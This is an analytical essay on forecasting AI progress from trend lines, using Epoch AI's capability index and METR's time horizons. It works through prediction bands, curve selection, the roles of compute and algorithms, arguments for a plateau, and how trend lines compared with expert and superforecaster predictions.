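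The formula assumes that the residuals are independent and that the trend continues. The band therefore doesn't account for progress speeding up or slowing down, which is why a score outside it can be evidence that the trend has changed.

### A forecast for November 2026

Here are the nine record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, with the line fitted to them:

| Model | Release | ECI | Line | Residual |
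|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.9 | −1.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.4 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 145.1 | −0.5 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 147.6 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 149.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 151.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 153.4 | −0.3 |
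| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 154.2 | +0.8 |

The average date is 4 June 2025 and the average score is 147.4. With time in years, the numerator of the slope formula is 18.56 and the denominator is 1.418, so the slope is 13.1 points a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 11.3 to 14.9. Epoch AI's published figure is 14 points a year because its fit includes four more records, up to June 2026.

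Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, 1.431 years after the average date. The forecast for that day is:

147.4 + 13.1 × 1.431 ≈ 166.2

The residuals have a typical size, s, of 1.14 points. The three terms under the square root are 1, 0.11 and 1.44, so by this date uncertainty about the slope (1.44) adds more to the width of the band than the scatter of individual models (1). The half-width of the 90% band is 1.89 × 1.14 × √2.55, or 3.4 points, which gives a range of 162.7 to 169.6.

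Four other models set records between the end of the fit and the summer, so we can check the line on the way:

| Model | Release | Forecast | 90% band | Score | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–158.8 | 156.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.2 | 154.6–159.9 | 158.6 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.0 | 156.2–161.8 | 161.7 | +2.7 |
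| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 160.7 | 157.8–163.6 | 162.5 | +1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 166.2 | 162.7–169.6 | 174 | +7.8 |

The first four were inside the band, though GPT-5.5 Pro was barely inside. Fable 5.2 was far outside it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the model's score of 174 was a new record, above GPT-6 Astra's 169.

The miss is easier to interpret as time. At 13.1 points a year, the line takes 7.2 months to rise 7.8 points, so it would not have reached 174 until mid-June 2027. Misses measured in time can also be compared across different scales, because seven months early means the same on the ECI as on a graph of time horizons.

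How surprising the score is depends on which line we use. Epoch AI's line, which includes the four records from the first half of 2026, gives 167.9 for 9 November. That reduces the miss to 6.1 points, or about five months. Its 90% band is also wider, from about 164.4 to 173.9, so a score of 174 is almost exactly at its upper edge.

Epoch AI instead builds its band by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index, surrounding each line with its own t distribution, and averaging those distributions. The band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of that average. This method accounts for errors in the scores, which the textbook formula treats as ordinary scatter. The band also widens as the forecast extends, because the 500 lines have different slopes. It was 6.1 points wide in June 2025 and would be 10.1 by January 2027.

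Both bands are for the score of a model that sets a record, not the best score available on a given day. On 13 August 2026, Epoch AI's line was at 164.5, but no published score had passed Fable 5's 162.5 from June. A forecaster predicting the best public score on a fixed date should expect it to be somewhat below the line, unless a model has just set a new record.

### Use one release of the data

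Epoch AI estimates all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can change the scores of old models. The table above therefore differs slightly from what a forecaster would have seen in December 2025. It also mixes two releases of the index. The line comes from the September scores, and the 174 comes from the November scores, after Epoch AI had switched to its Bayesian method. Bogaart and colleagues put the average effect of that switch at about one point for models stronger than GPT-4.

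Individual scores can move by more than that:

| Model | Release covering models to December 2025 | September 2026 table | Later model pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | 153 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | 155 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 150.0 | 152 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 100.3 | 102.6 | 92 |

The first column is from an earlier Epoch AI analysis of the frontier, and the last is from Epoch AI pages such as *GPT-5.2*, *Claude Opus 4.5* and *Baichuan2-13B*. Baichuan2-13B is an old, weak model that no frontier forecast would use. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro changed places, so even the list of record-setting models can depend on the release.

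These pages also give the best score on the index as 173, so Fable 5.2's score has already dropped by about a point. The new method replaces perfect scores with 99.9% because its equations can't handle exactly 100%. Tim H points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) that the results are sensitive to that choice.

None of this is large enough to explain the miss. If the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, the last model in the fit, rose by two points, the forecast for November would rise by only 1.3 points. Score changes of this size could explain a smaller miss, so the right procedure is to download one release of the data, fit the line to its older models and compare the line with its newer ones. A forecaster who publishes a prediction should save the data behind it and refit the line when the scores change.

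### Choosing between curves

A curve could also fit the nine points. Adding a squared term to the line gives a quadratic, which always fits the past at least as well, because a line is just a quadratic whose squared term is zero. Here the quadratic reduces the typical miss on the nine models from 1.00 to 0.95 points.

The quadratic's forecasts are worse. The curve bends slightly downward, mostly because o1-mini scored low and o1 and o3 scored high. For 9 November 2026 it gives 161.9, about 12 points too low. It peaks at around 168 in mid-2028 and then declines, so on this curve no model would ever score 174. The extra term had fitted noise in a few early scores, and the resulting error grew with the square of the distance forecast.

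Forum writers have run into the same problem with METR's data. On a logarithmic axis, a quadratic fits the record time horizons much better than a straight line does. Two straight segments fit better still, with a breakpoint in March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon. The two curves are close together over the past but give very different forecasts, because the doubling time is constant after the breakpoint in the two-segment fit but keeps shrinking in an upward-bending quadratic.

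Suppose the horizon now doubles three times a year on both the segmented curve and the quadratic, but on the quadratic this rate rises by half a doubling per year each year. After three years, the horizon has doubled 9 times on the segmented curve and 11.25 times on the quadratic. The quadratic then gives a horizon almost five times as long, although today's data might barely distinguish the two curves.

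The forum comparison used the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to guard against overfitting. For least-squares fits it is:

AIC = n × ln(Σ residual² / n) + 2k

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, and a lower AIC is better. Each extra parameter adds 2, so it improves the AIC only if it lowers the first term by more than 2. On the nine ECI models, the quadratic's smaller residuals lower that term by only 0.9, so the AIC correctly selects the line.

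The segmented fit has the lower AIC on METR's data, which is reasonable evidence that the slope changed but weaker evidence about the next three years. The AIC measures how well a curve fits the data used to fit it, with a penalty for complexity, and does not test forecasts. It also counts the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, although the software tried many dates and kept the best.

A more direct test is to hide the later data and see which curve predicts it. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight candidates. In the table, y is the score (or the logarithm of the time horizon) and t is the number of years since the first model in the data:

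| Curve | Formula | How fast the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | At a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | At a constant rate for each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or one with a single breakpoint | At a constant rate that may change once |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Faster over time, but the rate grows only logarithmically |
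| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Faster by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Faster as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Faster by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Without limit as t approaches t₀ |

The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which is why people associate it with a technological "singularity". When the measure is METR's time horizon, y is the logarithm of the horizon, so an exponential curve means that the horizon's growth rate itself grows exponentially.

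Epoch AI required c to be zero or more in the quadratic, so on the nine models above its version would have reduced to the straight line. None of its smooth curves can bend downward, so among those curves the test could compare steady progress with various kinds of acceleration but not with a gradual slowdown.

The procedure, expanding-window cross-validation, simulates forecasting with an update after every release. It first fits each curve to the data up to an early cutoff, which was June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for METR's horizons, so that each curve has at least four or five points to fit. It then uses each curve to predict the later scores, adds one observation to the window, and repeats.

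At each step, Epoch AI measured the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) on the next point alone and on all the points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had picked six months as the main test in advance, so it could not later choose the period that favoured a particular curve. Six months is long enough to count as forecasting but short enough to leave a useful number of tests in a few years of data.

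The nine-model fit can serve as one step of such a test. Its window ends in December 2025, and the four records from February to June 2026 fall within the next six months. The line missed them by 0.0, 1.3, 2.7 and 1.8 points, a root mean square error of 1.8. The unconstrained quadratic missed them by 0.8, 2.4, 4.3 and 3.9 points, a root mean square error of 3.1. A forecaster using this test would have dropped the quadratic by June, before its much larger miss in November.

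The result of one step can be luck, and even the average over many steps can depend on a single model. So Epoch AI repeated the ranking, leaving out each observation in turn, or each continuous tenth of the data in the daily versions. A curve stayed among the best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

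Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best on three of Epoch AI's four measures, but several accelerating curves came close enough that Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. The two-line fit also benefited from hindsight. Someone fitting the ECI in June 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI didn't release the first ones until September. The test fits each curve without the later scores, but the people who choose which curves to try can already see those scores.

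## Why progress has followed straight lines, and what could bend them

A straight line can predict well even if no one knows why it is straight. The simplest explanation is that capability rises with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, while companies multiply it by a roughly constant factor each year. The logarithm turns this exponential growth into a straight line. Steady improvement in training methods has the same effect, because it lets the same amount of computing power produce a more capable model.

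### Compute and algorithms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer spends on training a model. Ho and colleagues relate it to capability with this equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is capability on the paper's original scale, F is training compute, and k sets how much capability rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor. The last term, b, is the quality of the algorithms, which includes everything that lets a developer get more from the same compute, such as better data.

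Suppose compute grows exponentially, so that F = F₀ × e^(gt), and b rises by a fixed amount a each year. Then:

C = (k × ln F₀ + b₀) + (kg + a) × t

The first bracket is constant, so capability rises in a straight line with slope kg + a.

Ho and colleagues' central estimates are 0.168 for k and 0.297 units a year for a. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, which leaves 0.253 for compute. Dividing that by k gives g = 1.51, and e^1.51 is about 4.5, so compute must have grown about 4.5-fold a year. The same calculation for algorithms gives e^(0.297/0.168), so their improvement was worth about a sixfold yearly increase in compute. Together, the growth in compute and the better algorithms were worth as much as a 26-fold yearly increase in compute with no change in algorithms.

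The 4.5 is a remainder, so it absorbs any error in the other three numbers. The least certain of them is k. Across the industry, newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ in compute. They had enough data for only three, all from Meta and each with four models:

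| Family | k | Algorithms, units a year | Efficiency gain a year (95% interval) | Compute growth needed to reach 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) | 4.0× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) | 4.3× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) | 3.5× |

A smaller k means that added compute produces less improvement, so algorithms must account for more of the progress. The share of progress due to algorithms is 47% with the LLaMA 2 figures and 73% with the LLaMA 3.1 figures. The efficiency gain could be anywhere from none (1×) to 50-fold a year. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

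Other estimates are just as far apart. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold each year, compared with about threefold in older work. The result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training.

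A low estimate of gains in training efficiency comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), in which Patel and Han trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. However, the models were tiny, each trained with at most 10^19 FLOP, and the experiment left out everything after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

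Anthropic credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply in the same thread points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

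If outside estimates of compute are too high for recent models in general, calculations like Ho and colleagues' overstate compute's share of progress. An algorithmic share above their central estimate of 54% would also fit with *My picture of the present in AI*, which puts that share at perhaps 60% to 80%. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms.

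### What a change in each term would do

The logarithm also helps explain why the line has been so steady. Even large changes in the growth of compute or efficiency move the slope only a little, as the formula shows with the central estimates:

| Scenario | Compute growth a year | Efficiency gain a year | Slope, ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 4.5× | 6× | 13 |
| Compute grows twice as much | 9× | 6× | 16 |
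| Efficiency gains are twice as large | 4.5× | 12× | 16 |
| Compute growth slows | 2× | 6× | 10 |
| Compute stops growing | 1× | 6× | 7 |
| Algorithms alone double the slope | 4.5× | 155× | 26 |

For algorithms alone to double the slope, they would have to improve almost three times as fast, measured by the yearly rise in b. This could happen, for example, if AI systems took over much of the research.

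Unlike faster growth in compute, a one-time burst shifts the capability trend line upward without making it steeper. If a company trains one model with five times the compute that the trend implies, the model gains 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, about six months of normal progress. If compute then returns to its usual growth rate, so does capability. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes such a burst as bringing future capabilities into the present. A forecaster cannot tell from a single high score whether compute has jumped once or started growing faster.

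A new training method can raise scores at once and then keep improving, as reinforcement learning for reasoning did starting in 2024. If a method starts with a small share of the compute budget, the compute spent on it can grow faster than the total budget for a while, but this extra growth has to end when the method takes up most of the budget.

The most predictable cause of a downward bend would be slower growth in compute. At 4.5-fold a year, compute grows about 1,800-fold in five years. Better chips can supply part of that increase, but the rest requires more chips, more electricity and more money, and none of these can grow that fast indefinitely.

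The table probably understates the effect of a compute slowdown, because it assumes that algorithms would keep improving at their old rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes instead that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. In its model, the logarithm of the time horizon grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If compute growth fell from 4.5-fold to twofold a year, both logarithms would grow 54% more slowly, and a four-month doubling time would become about nine months. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate, the doubling time would become only about five and a half months.

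Compute also affects the value of algorithmic improvements, because some work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. If compute stopped growing, there would be no larger runs to make new improvements of this kind more valuable.

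Davidson expects the loss to be small. Suppose a company trains a model with 1 × 10^25 FLOP one year and another with 3 × 10^25 the next, and the old algorithms would have needed 10 × 10^25 to match the second model. The new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient. They might still be 2.5 times as efficient when tested at the first year's scale. These numbers are made up too, and only AI companies have the data to replace them. Whitfill and colleagues' mechanism matters more if research depends mainly on compute for experiments than if it depends mainly on ideas and labor.

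Data could also run short. Patel and Han point out that nobody is producing another internet's worth of text, and that careful selection can improve a fixed collection only so much. They did not test whether AI-written text can fill the gap, and they say they have no particular reason to expect a stall.

### The case for a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) gives the fullest statistical argument that a plateau is near. It fits an S-shaped logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The fit puts the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and begins to flatten, at 6 June 2025, which would mean the slowdown had already begun when the paper came out.

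Ge and colleagues' curve is typically off by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But they acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable, because they chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. The last few models dominate any fit in minutes, and their horizons happened to rise in a fairly straight line between late 2024 and late 2025. Nearly all the evidence for an inflection comes from that year.

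Their second model is more interesting, because it includes a cause. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the base model (the model as it is before reasoning training) and one from reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues suggest that base models improved exponentially until scaling them became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept total ability growing. In the fit, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

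They also prove a general result about several technologies whose contributions multiply, when each follows a logistic curve and their inflections are spread out over time. A logistic curve grows exponentially well before its inflection and is flat well after it, so on a logarithmic axis it starts as a rising straight line and then levels off. The slope of the product on that axis therefore drops each time a technology matures, and reaches zero after the last one does. The slope stays constant only if new technologies arrive as fast as old ones mature.

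Flight speed records followed this pattern, as Scott Alexander describes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Turbojets replaced propellers, ramjets replaced turbojets, and each technology raised the record until it reached its own limit. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for the next technology. So the dispute about AI is partly about whether new methods will keep coming, which can't be determined from a curve fitted to past scores.

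METR objects to logistic fits in general. The left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. The algebra shows why. A logistic curve with ceiling L, growth rate r and inflection date t₀ is:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before its midpoint t₀, a logistic curve with ceiling L and growth rate r is almost exactly the exponential L × e^(−r·t₀) × e^(rt). Doubling L and moving t₀ one doubling time later therefore leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. Even when the exponential has reached a tenth of the lower ceiling, the curve with that ceiling is 9% below the exponential and the curve with the doubled ceiling is 5% below it. METR's choice of tasks alone can shift a time horizon by a factor of two, so no one could detect that difference of four percentage points in its data.

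The objection also applies to forecasts without a ceiling, since data from before the inflection point can't rule one out. Ge and colleagues accept this, and say they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. The objection is weaker against their first curve, which puts the newest models past the inflection point. If those models were past it, the data would contain some information about the ceiling, though later models provide a better test.

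A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. The first curve reached that point in June 2025 and passed close to GPT-5's 137 minutes in August, so its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR had already published a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. Less than two weeks after that date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours is more than twice that ceiling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* then reported METR's finding of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

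The two-part model is consistent with these results, because it allows fast growth until mid-2026. METR's tasks cannot test it much further, since they don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, but the ECI provides a rough check. A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection, so under this model, base and reasoning ability together could at most quadruple the horizon after June 2026. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, the ECI record rose by about 11 points. At 4.5 to 5 points per doubling, that is a four- to sixfold increase in the horizon. This is weaker evidence than the direct measurements, because the conversion comes from much less capable models, but it shows no sign of a plateau.

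OpenAI has since published the log-perplexity of its base models on a sample of code that they did not see in training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A lower figure means better predictions. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models came almost three years apart. In that time the ECI record rose from 126 to 155, so most of OpenAI's progress must have come from later stages of training.

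Ge and colleagues were therefore largely right that OpenAI's base models had stalled, but the stall ended. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two line segments to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

One explanation, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then used the accumulated research and spare compute all at once. If so, part of the improvement is a one-time gain. The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. If the improvement is real, it is a clear case of a component that flattened and later started growing again, which a logistic curve can't do.

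### How long do trends last?

Alexander argues that if you know nothing about what causes a trend, the best guess is that it will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made the trend about seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that it ends within the next two years.

To derive this, assume that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend of age T ends within the next s years only if that fraction is greater than T / (T + s), so:

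P(ends within s years) = 1 − T / (T + s)

With T = 7 and s = 2, this is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance reaches 50% when s equals T, so the median remaining life is seven years. The average is infinite, because the formula assigns a small probability to extremely long lives.

This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. It has no typical lifespan, so a seven-year-old trend and a 700-year-old one have the same chance of doubling their age. With a different exponent, α, the chance of ending is 1 − (T / (T + s))^α, which is 40% if α is 2 and 12% if α is 0.5. Alexander himself is unsure what a Pareto distribution means in the case of AI.

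The random-moment assumption is doubtful too. People started paying attention to AI trend lines after the lines had become impressive, so a forecaster who looks only at conspicuous trends might see them unusually late in their course.

The choice of starting date matters even more. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape. If the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 was such a change, the current trend was about two and a quarter years old in December 2026. The chance of another change within two years is then 2 / 4.25, or 47%. This figure includes the chance that progress speeds up, as well as the chance that it slows or stops. Forecasters should use the shorter history to estimate the chance that the slope stays the same, but they can reasonably use the longer one to estimate the chance that AI stops improving.

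The argument is most useful against the claim that a trend must end soon because every exponential ends eventually. Alexander cites official forecasts of solar power, which predicted year after year that growth was about to level off. He also says that people who understand the underlying process well should rely on that understanding instead of the rule. For instance, if chip factories are already at full capacity and new ones take three years to build, those facts are much better evidence about compute in the next three years than the age of the trend.

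### Reasoning from first principles

For tasks that AI can't do at all, every score is zero, so extending the trend line gives a flat forecast that is wrong once AI begins to succeed. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives an example from 2016, when the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do. His list did not include programming, mathematics, image generation or reading comprehension, and nobody could have forecast progress on them by extending the results of the systems he described.

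Erdil instead asks what a task requires and whether developers can supply it. For tasks people can do, the resources of a human brain are enough. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, for a total of about 10^24 operations of "training". Developers already use more computation than that, and on most tasks they have at least as much data as a person sees. Erdil concludes that the missing requirement is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

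To estimate when they might find one, Erdil starts from an upper limit of 10^45 FLOP for evolution's search. Developers had probably used between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP in total by early 2025. Erdil treats each tenfold increase from 10^30 to 10^45 as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. An expected thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of these 15 tenfold increases, a 20% chance. Halving that to allow for errors in the model gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil considers this estimate too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

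The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed limit, and no benchmark result can show which limit is right. If 10^35 FLOP were certain to be enough, the same calculation would give three factors out of five, or 60%.

The method is more convincing as a way to predict the order in which abilities will arrive. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement but very little time to refine abstract reasoning, so people are probably much further from the best possible performance at science than at walking. Erdil therefore expects scientific work to be easier to automate than its difficulty for people suggests. Ranking tasks by how hard people find them would give the opposite order.

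Erdil recommends extrapolation for forecasting the pace of progress on tasks that AI already does with some competence, and reasoning from first principles for tasks it can't yet do or does very badly. This is a good starting rule. Extrapolation should usually be more accurate for predicting a benchmark score a year ahead when models already score well above the guessing rate, because arguments about what ought to be hard have no comparable record of precise short-term forecasts.

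Reasoning about causes should override the trend line when the ability has no useful scores yet, or when a specific change in an input falls within the forecast period and is large enough to matter. Examples of such a change are a confirmed delay in data centers and a much larger training run already under way. With a change like this, the forecaster can put the input's new growth rate into the formula and adjust the slope, as in the table of scenarios. A general feeling that progress must slow down soon isn't enough, because it doesn't give the forecaster a growth rate to use.

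## How trend lines have compared with experts and forecasters

Some people claim that trend lines have forecast AI better than experts have. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, argued in September 2025 that extending straight lines on graphs may look simplistic but probably gives a better picture of the future than most experts do, even experts in the field.

He also made dated predictions. The first was that models could work by themselves for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. At the time, the longest time horizon was GPT-5's, at 2 hours 17 minutes, so eight hours was 1.8 doublings away. The horizon would reach eight hours in late August 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and in mid-March if it doubled every four.

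Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. On that measure, Schrittwieser's prediction came true about four months early. But a 50% horizon is a generous standard for "able to work", since the model fails half the tasks of that length. At 80% success, METR's longest horizon in May 2026 was only 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a regular expert survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Schrittwieser also predicted that a model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and that models would often outperform them by the end of 2027. Those predictions are harder to score because he didn't tie them to a particular test.

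Some early critics have changed their minds. The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* criticized the use of straight-line arguments to justify very short timelines. In 2026 its author added a note saying, "It looks like I was wrong!" Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objected instead to a prediction, drawn from METR's graph, that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest mental tasks that take people over an hour. That kind of prediction can fail even if the trend line holds, because it depends on what a score means. The comparisons below are mostly about the scores themselves.

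### The record before 2025

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7% to 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, but the best model scored 67.5%. A trend line would have been little help on MATH, because the benchmark was a few months old and had almost no earlier scores to extend.

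A larger tournament in 2022 collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. Four were about AI benchmarks or contests, and both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

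| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The institute also compared people's forecasts with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but didn't clearly beat the extended trend.

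Most of the 38 questions were about subjects other than AI, such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so the overall result doesn't show how well trend lines did on AI. It therefore supports Schrittwieser less strongly than it appears to. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule did well on those questions but would have done very badly on MATH. The forecasters were also not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

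David Owen's 2024 study of benchmark predictability extrapolated AI performance from training compute instead of dates. When Owen extended the trend to models with ten times as much compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a large group of tasks and 18 points for a single task. Averaging over many tasks cancels much of the noise. Ho and colleagues, citing Owen, add that forecasting is especially hard before a benchmark's scores reach the steep part of their curve.

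### The line that missed in 2024

Trend lines have also failed badly. In early September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the ECI record at 130 points. Epoch AI puts the slope for models without reasoning at 6 points a year, and extending that slope gives about 137 points for September 2025. GPT-5 had reached 150 by then, a score the extended line would not reach until October 2027.

A steeper fit reduces the forecast error but doesn't eliminate it. Excluding GPT-4, the slope for non-reasoning models is 10.8 points a year and the forecast is about 143. Both slopes also include a few models released after September 2024, which a forecaster at that time could not have used.

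The reason was that reasoning models arrived that same month. Anyone who tried o1-preview in its first week had evidence of a change that none of the earlier scores contained. Access to such evidence should be the main advantage people have over a trend line, and the forecasts for 2025 show how well they used it.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the year. Epoch AI later compared 421 people's forecasts with what happened. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. They expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

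| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
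| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, after AI Digest had written the survey, which is why two benchmarks have two starting scores.

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Its largest error was on Cybench, where it was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on the few dozen written explanations from forecasters. Some forecasters said the benchmark seemed hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

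On the logit scale, the forecasters' errors on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified were both large, in opposite directions, and closer in size than they look in percentage points. Forecasters expected about half as much progress on Cybench as there was. On SWE-bench Verified, their forecast was only 7 percentage points too high, but if they started from o3's 71.7%, they expected about twice as much progress as there was. SWE-bench Verified probably contains some faulty questions, which would make the last few points harder to gain.

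SWE-bench Verified is also one of the few cases where someone published a trend-based forecast of the same quantity at about the same time as the survey. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on past results from 38 models. They chose a two-step method that predicts a model's Elo rating (a score based on people's comparisons of models' answers) from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. They forecast that the best agents would score 87% by the start of 2026, but warned that this might be too low because it left out recent gains from letting models think longer. The forecast was 6 points too high, about the same error as the survey median, which was 7 points too high.

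Forecasts of FrontierMath scores improved a lot after OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 24%. Before the report, the median forecast was about 28%, which was about 30% below the eventual score. Afterwards it was about 45%, or about 10% too high, so people overreacted slightly. The 24% was itself a little misleading, since it came from OpenAI's own test and Epoch AI's highest figure for o3 was 18.7%.

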